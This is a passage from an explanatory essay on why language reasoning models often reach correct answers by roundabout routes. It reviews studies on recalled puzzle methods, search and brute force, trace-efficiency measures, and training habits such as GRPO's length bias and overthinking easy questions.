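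Malek and colleagues changed the 13 purple chameleons to 15. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, which turns all 47 maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by calculating the remainder again. The remainder now starts at 0, and among the single-colour endings only all-maroon also gives 0. From this, o1 concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon.

That doesn't follow, because a remainder that never changes can rule out an ending but can't prove that the chameleons will ever reach it. o1's answer is correct, but its long working doesn't establish it. If o1 had added that the 15 purple chameleons could meet the 15 yellow ones, its solution would have been valid, and the calculation with remainders would have been unnecessary. Gemini 1.5 Pro also recalled the argument from remainders, but made mistakes in it and answered no.

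### When the old method stops working

Luchins's control problem has a counterpart for language models. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in a collection from American mathematics competitions. They wrote two variations of each problem, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it does not. Both variations have a different correct answer from the original.

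OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple variations and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. The hard variations also require more mathematics, so some of the drop on them is unrelated to memorization. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, but these figures are only rough estimates.

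In one example, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variation, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter has to sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the middle one must also present second, which has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/36. In some of 20 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three had to be neighbours, but then went back to the original problem and answered 1/12. It got the right answer in half of the 20 attempts.

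In another case, o1-mini did extra work that only the original problem required. The original asked for all the integers that satisfied an equation, while the new version asked for just the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, the model found two solutions, 10 and 13, and gave both. Finding 13 was unnecessary but harmless, and the answer was wrong only because the model included it. In the other 15 attempts, the model correctly answered 10.

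*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that write long traces often notice that a familiar method doesn't fit a problem and use it anyway. In one of its puzzles, based on Fibonacci's question about how fast rabbits multiply, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model took this to mean temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. On the altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode showed awareness of the changed conditions in 96% of attempts, but only 38% of those attempts ended in the right answer.

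Switching off thinking mode often improved accuracy on the puzzles. Qwen3-32B rose from 37% to 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 53% to 73%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. Cutting Qwen3-32B's trace short raised its accuracy on altered AIME competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered it on the original versions from 73% to 29%. The long trace helped the model solve the familiar problems, but it also gave the model more opportunity to treat an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one.

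Jang and colleagues also estimated how much of the old solution a trace can contain before accuracy falls. They split each trace into paragraphs and used a program that measures similarity of meaning to check whether each paragraph was closer to the old solution or to the correct new one. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the old solution, then dropped sharply. The measure is crude, since a paragraph may resemble the old solution just because both are about rabbits. But the result suggests that models often recover after partly recalling an old solution, and a reader would see such a trace as a detour followed by a correct answer.

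### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that written steps help a model retrieve something close to its training data. If so, recall would be the normal case. He calls the process "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He told Quanta Magazine that the written steps work like words people mumble to jog their memory. They don't need to describe any reasoning, as long as they make a useful continuation more likely. Training on problems with checkable answers gives the model many examples of what solution steps look like, and it learns to combine similar steps into something plausible.

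On this view, the model takes a detour because it retrieves steps that suited similar problems, and some of them are unnecessary for this one. Search would also produce unnecessary steps, so the hypothesis is only worth testing where recall and search would produce different results.

Changing a puzzle's story should make little difference to a model that works from the logic, but a model that retrieves solutions to similar-looking problems should do better on a trivial puzzle once it no longer resembles a famous one. Malek and colleagues tested this by giving 64 of their easy puzzles a new setting while keeping the logic the same. The chameleons, for instance, became fans of three football clubs who switch to the third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%.

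This supports Kambhampati, but two choices in how the puzzles were selected exaggerate the effect. The researchers picked the easy puzzles partly because models failed them. They then had a model write each new version and kept it only if that model could solve it. The smaller improvement for o3 may mean that stronger models depend less on resemblance, although o3 also had less room to improve.

If a model is retrieving a solution, its answer should also sometimes contain material from the wrong puzzle. Malek and colleagues give an example in which a man takes socks from a drawer in the dark and needs one for each foot. Two are enough, because the puzzle doesn't require them to match. The puzzle was altered from one whose answer is 38, but o1 answered 4, which is the answer to another puzzle about matching socks of three colours. It's hard to see how a search based on the actual question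 would reach 4.

Some results fit the retrieval hypothesis less well. Huang and colleagues looked for models that simply repeated their answer to the original problem, and found only one clear case of identical text. Whatever the models retrieved was mostly a method or an assumption rather than a stored passage. o1-mini also lost no accuracy on the simple variations, so it must have been applying its methods to the new problems correctly. Kambhampati can accept both results because he says the retrieval is only approximate, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If "approximate" retrieval includes choosing a method, fitting it to new conditions and combining it with other methods, then it includes much of what others call reasoning. A proper test would require saying in advance how far a problem can be from anything in the training data before retrieval fails.

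Kambhampati does think that a model can follow a procedure only for about as many steps as its training has prepared it for. He thinks Apple researchers exposed this limit in 2025, when models' accuracy collapsed on long puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the collapse came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. If Bubeck is right, the collapse isn't evidence of a limit in language models in general.

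### People recall methods too

People also rely on remembered methods, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason. Someone who uses B − A − 2C on jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts still has to work out 49 − 23 − 6, just as a student who does long division by the book's method still has to do the arithmetic. That counts as genuine reasoning here, even though the method is longer than necessary.

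The seven river crossings are weaker evidence of reasoning. The farmer's puzzle has no numbers to replace, so a model can reproduce the entire plan without working anything out. Claude 3 Opus may have kept track of who was on which bank, but the answer would look the same if it hadn't. Recalling a method is therefore better evidence of reasoning than recalling a finished solution, because the model still has something to compute.

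Adapting a method can also involve reasoning that was not in the original. In the round-table problem, a solver can remember that the probability of three neighbours is 1/12, notice that the order now matters, and multiply by 1/3. Huang and colleagues tried to encourage this by showing models the original problem and its solution before the hard variation. Large models then adapted the solution to solve 24% to 40% of the problems they had previously got wrong. However, they also failed many they had previously solved, because they followed the original solution without adapting it. For most models, the overall gain was below five percentage points.

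Examples in a prompt don't always create a mental set, though. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models worked examples before asking them math questions. The examples improved accuracy but did not change the number of steps the models took. The paper still describes the models' use of several steps, where a person might need one, as a sign of a mental set. This inference is doubtful because the models may have needed to write those steps down.

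Recalling a familiar puzzle can also lead to a short answer. When GPT-4 Turbo took the wolf, the goat and the cabbage across in one trip, it mentioned the traditional puzzle and explained that the compartments made this version different. It had evidently recalled the same puzzle as the models that answered with seven crossings, but it took the compartments into account.

To test whether a model that gives the long answer can also find the short one, we can follow Luchins and ask a second question that the old solution can't satisfy, for instance by allowing the farmer only one crossing. Like the students who had done ten practice problems, a model that then loads all three compartments can find the short route, even if its first answer came from memory.

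## Searching, with dead ends and brute force

A solver that can't recall a suitable method has to look for one, and some of its attempts will fail. If the answer includes those failed attempts, it is roundabout because the solver was working on the problem.

### A search written out in text

Suppose someone has weights of 50, 40, 30, 13 and 12 grams and wants to pick some that total exactly 65 grams. A simple way to search is to start with the heaviest weight, keep adding the heaviest one that still fits, and go back one choice after getting stuck. Written out, the search looks like this:

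1. Take 50. That leaves 15, so 40 and 30 are too heavy.
2. Add 13. That leaves 2, and 12 is too heavy. Go back to 50.
3. Add 12 instead. That leaves 3, and nothing is light enough. Give up on 50.
4. Take 40. That leaves 25, so 30 is too heavy.
5. Add 13. That leaves 12.
6. Add 12. The total is 65.

The solver proposes a weight and checks what remains. If nothing fits, it returns to an earlier choice. Steps 1 to 3 are a detour, because the answer 40 + 13 + 12 = 65 is still correct without them.

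A shorter route starts with the last digits. Three of the weights end in 0, so the 5 at the end of 65 can only come from using 13 and 12 together. That leaves 40, which is one of the weights. Someone who notices this never picks up the 50-gram weight. Otherwise, they can't tell that 50 is a bad start until both ways of continuing have failed.

A language model can only add to its text, so its failed attempts stay in the reasoning trace, whereas a person working on paper can erase them. The model can still leave them out of the final solution.

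Dead ends are sometimes necessary. If the question also asks whether any other combination works, steps 1 to 3 become part of the proof, because they show that no solution contains the 50-gram weight.

Brute force means trying candidates one after another without an insight that rules most of them out. Five weights allow only 32 combinations, but each extra weight doubles the number, and 20 weights allow more than a million. If the extra weights also ended in 0, you could still tell immediately from the last digits that 13 and 12 belong in the answer.

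Changing the numbers, as in the tests described earlier, changes where a real search fails. If the target is 75 grams, the same procedure succeeds immediately with 50 + 13 + 12. If the target is 55 grams, it fails with 50, 40 + 13 and 40 + 12 before finding 30 + 13 + 12. But a model that could get the answer without writing out the search might still write plausible failures.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) gives an early example of a search that missed a short route. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 had to prove a statement from a list of assumptions, using a tool that certified its inferences. It wrote down all the assumptions correctly but kept trying to draw conclusions that did not follow. It eventually proved the statement by a long detour, although two of the assumptions directly implied it.

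### Working out more than the question asks

To count needless steps, researchers need to know the shortest solution. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, generated 500 arithmetic word problems by computer, each with a proof that they could show was the shortest. They then added premises that were irrelevant to the question. For correct solutions, they calculated

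efficiency = steps in the shortest proof / steps in the model's proof

This counts inferences rather than tokens, so a model doesn't lose points for wordy sentences.

In one problem, Llama-3.1-8B had to find how many parrots Eddie had. It first used irrelevant details in the text to work out that Rahel had 122 keys, Winnah had 53 packets and Imogene had 151 crayons. It then correctly found that Eddie had 26 parrots. Only four of its seven calculations were necessary, an efficiency of 57%.

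The model worked through the four kinds of object in the order the problem introduces them, finishing each before starting the next. Following one line of reasoning to its end before trying another is called depth-first search. Opedal and colleagues found that the order of steps in the two smaller models' solutions was closer to this than to breadth-first search, which advances all the lines together. They consider this result preliminary.

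The table shows how four models did. The efficiency scores come from problems with three groups of irrelevant premises. They count only the results a model worked out, not the facts it repeated from the question. In the "easy to tell apart" version, the irrelevant premises involve different people and objects from those in the question. In the "similar" version, a question about Bernhard's telescopes might come with premises about the telescopes of Bernhard's student.

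| Model | Correct, no irrelevant premises | Correct, three irrelevant groups | Efficiency, easy to tell apart | Efficiency, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 41.0% | 71.8% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8% | 23.5% | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 50.1% | 77.1% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 89.4% | 67.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 answered almost every problem correctly, yet when the irrelevant premises resembled the question, roughly a third of its calculations were unnecessary. (For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the researchers could only match the arithmetic, because these models did not write their solutions in the required format. Their scores are therefore less exact than the other two.)

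The models probably didn't recall these detours, because the problems were new and the needless results used the problems' own names and numbers. Nor were the models simply calculating everything they could, because their efficiency depended on how much the irrelevant premises resembled the question. They apparently used shared words as a clue to what mattered. This works when the irrelevant premises are about crayons and the question is about parrots, but it fails when both are about parrots.

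The models took more needless steps when the question gave the answer away, as in "Show that Yanick has 5 drones". On the problems with easily distinguished premises, Llama's efficiency fell from 71.8% to 57.6%. This result fits less well with a goal-directed search, because knowing the answer should help such a search, or at least do no harm. Opedal and colleagues suggest that word problems in the training data rarely take this form. If so, how well a model searches depends partly on how familiar the wording is.

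### Teaching a model to search

A later study trained models to waste fewer steps. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, used A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route to a goal. For each conclusion it could work from next, A* calculates

f = w + h

Here w is the cost of reaching that conclusion, and h is an estimate of the cost of getting from it to the goal. The algorithm always continues from the conclusion with the lowest f. If h is zero everywhere, the algorithm ignores the remaining cost and continues from the conclusion with the lowest w, which is known as Dijkstra's algorithm. If h is exact, it heads towards the goal. In the weights puzzle, an exact h would show from the start that 50 is a dead end.

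The researchers wrote out runs of these algorithms in English and trained two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct proofs and, in some versions, efficient ones. A proof counted as correct only if every step it needed was valid.

Before training, the models completed almost no proofs. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, the trained 3-billion-parameter model reached at best 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that had only seen examples in its prompt, reached 79.6% and 94.3%.

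The results were different on DeepRD, a set of longer problems with more wrong turnings. Models that had imitated A* with an exact h often failed, though their proofs were efficient when they succeeded. Models that had imitated Dijkstra's algorithm took many more unnecessary steps but solved the most new problems. A program that has already solved a problem can easily calculate an exact h, but this is hard for a model to learn when there are many possible routes. A model that has only learned to write the direct route has to guess which way to go, while one that has learned to explore can find out by trying different routes. Opedal and colleagues expect that more training data would improve the models that imitated the direct route.

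On these problems, steps that were unnecessary in hindsight helped the solver find the answer. But these models searched because researchers had taught them to, so the experiment doesn't show whether other models' detours also help them find answers.

Even a well-directed search can leave a needless step in a proof. In one ProofWriter example, the task is to prove that Gary is quiet, given that he is nice. The written proof derives that he is furry, then smart, then cold and finally quiet, but no later step uses the fact that he is smart. The algorithm includes this step because it derives everything that follows from a fact as soon as it takes that fact up, and one rule states that if Gary is nice, he is smart. The extra step comes from a systematic procedure, though a reader might mistake it for aimless searching.

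### Measuring how scattered a trace is

Researchers can count steps when every step has a fixed format, but the traces of reasoning models are usually loose prose. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) convert such a trace into a graph. Each point in the graph is a claim, such as "there is a tent in row 3, column 4", and arrows run from premises to the claims that the model inferred from them. The researchers then calculate what they call reasoning flow efficiency:

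η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

|V| is the number of claims in the graph. C* is the smallest set of claims that states the whole solution, and |C*| is the number of claims in it. H is an entropy, which measures how widely the reasoning spreads over the graph.

H can be calculated by picturing a litre of water poured in equal parts onto the claims that have no premises. The water runs along the arrows, divides equally where several leave the same claim, and drains away at claims that lead nowhere. Each claim's share, p, is the amount of water that passes through it divided by the sum of these amounts for all claims. Then H = −Σ p log p. It is low if most of the water passes through a few claims, and it reaches its maximum, log|V|, if every claim has an equal share.

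Take a tiny puzzle whose solution consists of the positions of two tents, so |C*| = 2. In a focused trace, four clues together establish the first tent, and the first tent establishes the second. A quarter of a litre passes through each clue and a full litre through each tent, which adds up to 3. The shares are therefore 1/12 for each clue and 1/3 for each tent. With natural logarithms, H is 1.56, and

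η = (log 6 − 1.56) / (log 6 − log 2) = 0.23 / 1.10 = 0.21

Suppose each clue also leads to a side claim that contributes nothing to the solution. The graph then has ten claims, and half of the water from each clue flows to its side claim. H rises to 2.16, and η falls to 0.14 / 1.61 = 0.09. The solution and the steps that establish it are unchanged.

However, η does not directly measure waste. In a trace of six claims, each following from the one before, the same amount of water passes through every claim, so H is log 6 and η is 0, even if all six are necessary. The measure gives higher scores to reasoning in which many clues lead to a few conclusions, so it suits grid puzzles better than long calculations.

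Berdoz and colleagues used it on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees on a grid to match the count given for each row and column. They analysed 85 correct traces by three models, on grids from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7.

Qwen3 235B solved the same Tents puzzle once with a focused trace and once with a diffuse one that spread over many side claims. A model reproducing a memorized solution would be unlikely to vary this much. Because of this variation, one roundabout solution is also weak evidence of how the model usually solves such puzzles, or even how it would solve this one next time.

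Longer traces were not noticeably more or less focused. The correlation between token count and η was −0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The extra tokens went mainly on checking the solution. The ratio of checking claims to claims that supported the solution tended to rise with length, with a correlation of 0.53. In the weights puzzle, an example of checking would be finding 40 + 13 + 12 and then adding the numbers again. So the length of a trace is a poor guide to how much searching it contains.

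Wandering was not associated with success either. The researchers compared 10 failed traces with 35 correct ones on grids of the same sizes. The failed traces had 256 claims on average and an η of 0.055, compared with 168 claims and 0.127 for the correct ones. Their first errors also came earlier, which may cause the wandering, since an early error gives the model more to sort out. Even in the correct traces, only 43% of the claims contributed to the solution.

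These graphs are approximate, because other language models extracted the claims and the arrows. The researchers inspected 200 of the inferences by hand and found 151 entirely correct. Most of the others lacked a premise.

Grid puzzles are also a limited test of reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) excludes puzzles such as Sudoku from its test because simple algorithms can solve them. A model that searches a grid may be following a procedure it learned in training. It still has to apply the procedure to new clues, so its search counts as genuine reasoning here, but the search doesn't show that the model could devise a method of its own.

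### Brute force where people used an insight

Many brainteasers can be solved by either search or insight, which makes them useful for comparing the two. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected 242 mathematical and 236 logic brainteasers from those that users of a puzzle website had rated hardest.

One of them is to arrange the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 into a prime number. The reversed number must also be prime, and so must every pair of neighbouring digits, read in either direction. There are 2,520 ways to arrange the digits. The human solution uses the fact that 9 can only stand next to 7, because 19 is prime but 91 is not, and 39 and 99 are not prime either. This and the limits on the other pairs rule out more than 99% of the arrangements, leaving nine that the person still has to test.

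Seven models attempted the brainteasers, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether each solution used brute force. All seven sometimes used it where the human solution did not. The stronger models did so less often, with much lower rates for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 than for a 1.5-billion-parameter model or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers also tested whether the models could summarize the human solutions. Brute force was more common on problems where a model's summary was inaccurate. Han and colleagues conclude that whatever prevents a model from understanding the insight also leads it to try candidates. Difficulty could explain the same pattern, though, since a hard problem might have a solution that is harder to summarize and an insight that is harder to find, even if neither affects the other.

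Hints provide more direct evidence because the researchers controlled which prompts included them. Models used less brute force when given a hint, so they could evidently use the problem's structure once the hint pointed it out, and had probably missed it before. Warning models that brute force would earn no credit also reduced its use, but only to a limited extent. The warning contained no information about the problem, so models that responded to it either already knew another method or presented their work differently.

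An example from o3 shows what missing the structure can look like. The answer to the puzzle is the six-digit number 416723. Under one clue, the sum of the digits must equal the number formed by the last two digits, and both are 23. A much longer clue involves adding six versions of the number: the number itself, the number with its digits rotated one place to the left or right, the number with its halves swapped, and the number with its pairs of digits rotated to the left or right. The first and last digits of the total must match the last two digits of the number.

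In the long clue, each digit appears once in every position across the six versions, so the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For example, if that sum is 23, the total is 2,555,553, which begins with 2 and ends with 3. Given the earlier clue, the match occurs exactly when the last two digits add up to less than 10. The human solution starts with this observation and is left with only a few candidates.

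o3 saved the long clue for last, so it had more candidates to consider. It then wrote out all six versions of 416723 and added them up. Han and colleagues suggest that the model treats long clues as hard ones and puts them off. This is often sensible, but here the longest clue was also the most useful.

A model, o3, made all of these judgments about brute force, including those about its own solutions. It judged only the solutions that the models presented, not their reasoning traces, and many of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained only an answer. A strong model could try hundreds of candidates in its trace, notice a pattern, and present only the pattern. The lower rates of brute force in stronger models may therefore partly reflect tidier presentation.

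The same caution applies to step counts. On the 30 hardest mathematical brainteasers, excluding a few outliers, the human solutions averaged 7.8 steps, o3's averaged 7.7, and those of DeepSeek-V3, an older model, averaged 12.4. But o3 counted the steps and grouped similar work together, so testing a whole list of candidates could count as one step.

Brute force can be genuine reasoning in the sense used here. o3 solved the six-digit puzzle by testing candidates against the clues, and different clues would have ruled out different numbers. Some guess-and-check answers are weaker because the model takes a shortcut, stopping at the first number that seems to fit without necessarily establishing that it is the right one. When the checking is sound, a detour is evidence that the model worked on the problem, but also that it missed the structure that would have saved most of the work. A solver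 who saw at once that the total was 111,111 times the sum of the digits would also have been reasoning, and would have shown a better understanding of the puzzle in far fewer lines.

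## Habits of length acquired in training

Training can make a model write at length whether or not the problem needs it. A roundabout route that comes from this habit is evidence of how developers trained the model, not of how it found the answer.

### A small model in a maze

To test whether a longer trace means a harder problem, researchers need a measure of difficulty. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to solve mazes by imitating A*, the shortest-route algorithm that Opedal and colleagues also used. They measured each maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* took to solve it.

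Each maze was a 30 × 30 grid with a start, a goal and some walls. The researchers had A* write a short record whenever it added a new cell to its search or finished with one. In one example without obstacles, the goal is four moves from the start, and A* writes 25 records while finding the route. The researchers ran A* on 500,000 mazes and trained the transformer from scratch to write the records and then the route. The transformer had about 380 million parameters and was trained on no other text.

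The model found a valid route through 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, but it solved only 5 of 100 grids with no obstacles. On some of the open grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. That is enough for about 6,000 records, but the open area had only 484 cells, and A* finishes with each cell at most once.

An empty grid is easy for A* but was unfamiliar to the model. The training mazes had no loops, so only one route connected any two cells, whereas an empty grid has many routes between them. On new mazes of the familiar kind, the model's traces tended to be longer when A* needed more operations, but this relationship disappeared on mazes with randomly scattered walls, which can contain loops. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, and they attribute the apparent match on familiar mazes to approximate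 recall.

The experiment shows that a small model can learn to write what looks like a search, at a length that has little to do with how much searching the problem requires. It doesn't show that such a model reaches correct answers by roundabout routes, because the researchers compared the lengths of all responses without analyzing the correct ones separately. On the empty grids, only five responses were correct.

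Large models differ from this one in important ways. They learn from many kinds of text, and developers then reward them for correct answers. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, did analyse correct answers separately. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, tasks such as adding up a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. DeepSeek had trained all five to imitate R1. The average length of a correct answer roughly followed

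length = a × n^α

where n is the number of items in the problem and a and α are constants fitted to each model. Larger problems therefore got longer correct answers. But a and α did not change systematically with model size, so the larger models could add up much longer lists without becoming more economical.

Adding numbers is presumably familiar to all these models, so this result doesn't contradict Palod and colleagues. Judging by the maze results, a long trace on an unfamiliar problem may not mean the problem was hard, even if the model's traces get longer as familiar problems get harder.

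### A bias in the training formula

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Once each attempt has its score A (positive if it beat its group's average, negative if it fell short), training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

G is the number of attempts, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and Aᵢ is its score. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the network's current probability for token t with its probability when the attempt was written. The clip function keeps this ratio within ε of 1, which limits how much one round of training can change the network's probabilities. At the start of a round every ρ is 1, so each token in attempt i has weight Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, apart from the constant 1/G.

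Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division by length tends to make a model's wrong answers longer. Suppose two wrong answers both have a score of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly per token.

For correct answers, the effect is the opposite. With a score of +1, each token of the 100-token answer gets ten times as much reinforcement as each token of the 1,000-token answer. The formula therefore favours short correct answers, so it can't by itself explain why a model would reach a correct answer by a detour.

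Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model once with GRPO and once with a corrected version that does not divide by length or by the standard deviation. Under both versions, responses grew longer as the model earned more reward. Under the original version, they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off, and wrong answers to the test problems were much longer than under the corrected one. So the growth in length that people took as a sign of developing reasoning in models like R1-Zero may come partly from the formula. The researchers also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found that all five divided by length, although the published PPO formula does not.

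Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is fairly unimportant in GRPO, because correct and wrong attempts generally balance out in a single step, but more serious in a related method called GSPO. The balance also depends on the training problems. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) explains that hard problems produce more wrong attempts, which push the length up until the model can solve most of the problems.

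In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that wrong answers often have longer traces than correct ones. The bias would produce this pattern, but so would hard problems, which lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

Training on human ratings, which developers used before they rewarded checkable answers, can also encourage longer responses. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites earlier work in which much of the improvement in ratings came from length rather than quality. This bias applies whether or not the answer is correct, so it could lengthen correct answers too.

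### How hard problems lengthen the answers to easy ones

A habit that a model picks up on hard problems may spread to easy ones, because the model can't predict which of its attempts will succeed. Wu, Chen and colleagues found evidence of this in *Anti-Length Shift* (2026). They collected questions that a model answered correctly in every attempt at the start of training. On such a question, each attempt's reward equals the group's average, so the advantage A is zero and GRPO gets no signal to change the answers. The answers still grew longer during training, whether or not the questions were in the training set.

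The researchers counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new approach. These words became more frequent on both easy and hard questions, but the increase was larger on hard ones. They argue that hard problems teach the model to write these words more often in general. Once a model has written "wait", it tends to keep reasoning, even if it has already reached a correct answer.

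Unlike the GRPO bias, this mechanism would explain correct answers with detours. The evidence for it is mostly that the words and the length increased together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. But answers to the easy questions also got longer when the researchers trained the model on example solutions instead of using GRPO, so GRPO's division by length can't be the whole explanation.

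Some of the habit forms before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already produced self-reflective phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected on its own work more often, but those responses were not necessarily more accurate.

### Copying the form of a long trace

Developers can also teach a model to write long traces by training it on another model's traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, and it began to write "Wait, but" and "Alternatively".

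To find out what the model was learning, they trained it on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview that they had damaged in various ways. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers instead | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
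| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues found that a model trained on traces full of false arithmetic improved almost as much as one trained on correct traces, as long as some of the digits were left unchanged. Training on correct steps in shuffled order gave no benefit. They conclude that the model learns mainly from how the steps in a trace follow from and respond to each other, and much less from the content of each step. The model presumably knew enough arithmetic before this training.

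The models trained on shuffled steps are the clearest example of a habit without a function. They wrote even longer responses than the model trained on correctly ordered traces, and used words like "wait" more often. More than 92% of their responses began with a phrase that signals a check or a change of approach, when there was nothing yet to check or change. These models were only about as accurate as the model before training, so their length and apparent self-correction were misleading signs of better reasoning.

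However, models can learn more than style from imitation. Training on properly ordered long traces improved accuracy by almost ten points, and on AIME problems it raised the average response from 825 tokens to 15,902. Training on short solutions from a public collection made the model worse, but the long and short solutions came from different sources, so the difference may not be due to length.

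A check can also be useful in training even if it does nothing for a particular answer. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which models' checks mostly confirmed what the models had already written, but including such checks in the training traces made the first attempt at an answer more accurate.

### Overthinking easy questions

The thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3 come from an early study of unnecessarily long reasoning, published by Chen and colleagues in December 2024. They found that reasoning models used on average about twenty times as many tokens on that question as conventional models (1,953% more). They also tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution was already correct.

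Both models gave more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. On the two easiest levels of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.6 solutions, compared with 3.9 on the two hardest, though its total token count increased with difficulty. If extra solutions were a response to difficulty, we would expect more of them on the hard problems.

Models can answer many easy questions without a reasoning trace. On the easy part of *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that used no thinking tokens scored about 81% to 97%.

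Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, suggest why models doubt some correct answers more than others. They had reasoning models answer each question 64 times without any working, to see what they would guess. DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess 2 when asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". With working, it counted 3, but then wrote that it might be making a mistake and continued.

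On letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems, the researchers found that traces were 21% to 43% longer when the models' guesses were further from the final answer than when they were close to it. The models needed about the same amount of text to reach their first answer whatever they had guessed, so harder questions probably don't explain the difference.

Two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model support this explanation. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. This reduced the amount it wrote afterwards by 31% to 53%. Accuracy hardly changed on letter counting, and on the 2025 AIME it rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, a difference of three problems.

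The other experiment changed the guesses themselves by training the model on statements about particular words. Its traces lengthened to 455 tokens after training on false statements about words it had guessed well, compared with 355 after training on false statements about other words. They shortened from 601 tokens to 412 after training on true statements about words it had guessed badly.

Doubts of this kind are partly a good sign, because models checked their answers more often when their guesses had been wrong. If a model would have guessed 2 but finishes with 3, the working probably changed its answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2% of one set of letter-counting questions right with working, while its most common guess was right on only 55.8%. But a reader who sees only the trace doesn't know what the model would have guessed, and models sometimes checked their answers even when their guesses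 had been right.

Models from 2026 can still write very long responses to problems with short solutions. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) asked models to prove that two programs always give the same output, writing the proof in a language that lets a computer check it. Of the 200 tasks, 21 had a one-line proof. On those tasks, the median response was 36,700 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 71,000 for GLM-5.2 and 38,000 for MiniMax-M3.

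Most of these responses failed, so they are weak evidence about detours to correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of the 21, GLM-5.2 two and MiniMax-M3 three. GLM-5.2 used at least 41,400 tokens on each of the 21, including the two it proved. Some of that text may not have been a detour, because the models could not test a proof and may have needed some reasoning to work out which single line would succeed.

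### Changing the recipe

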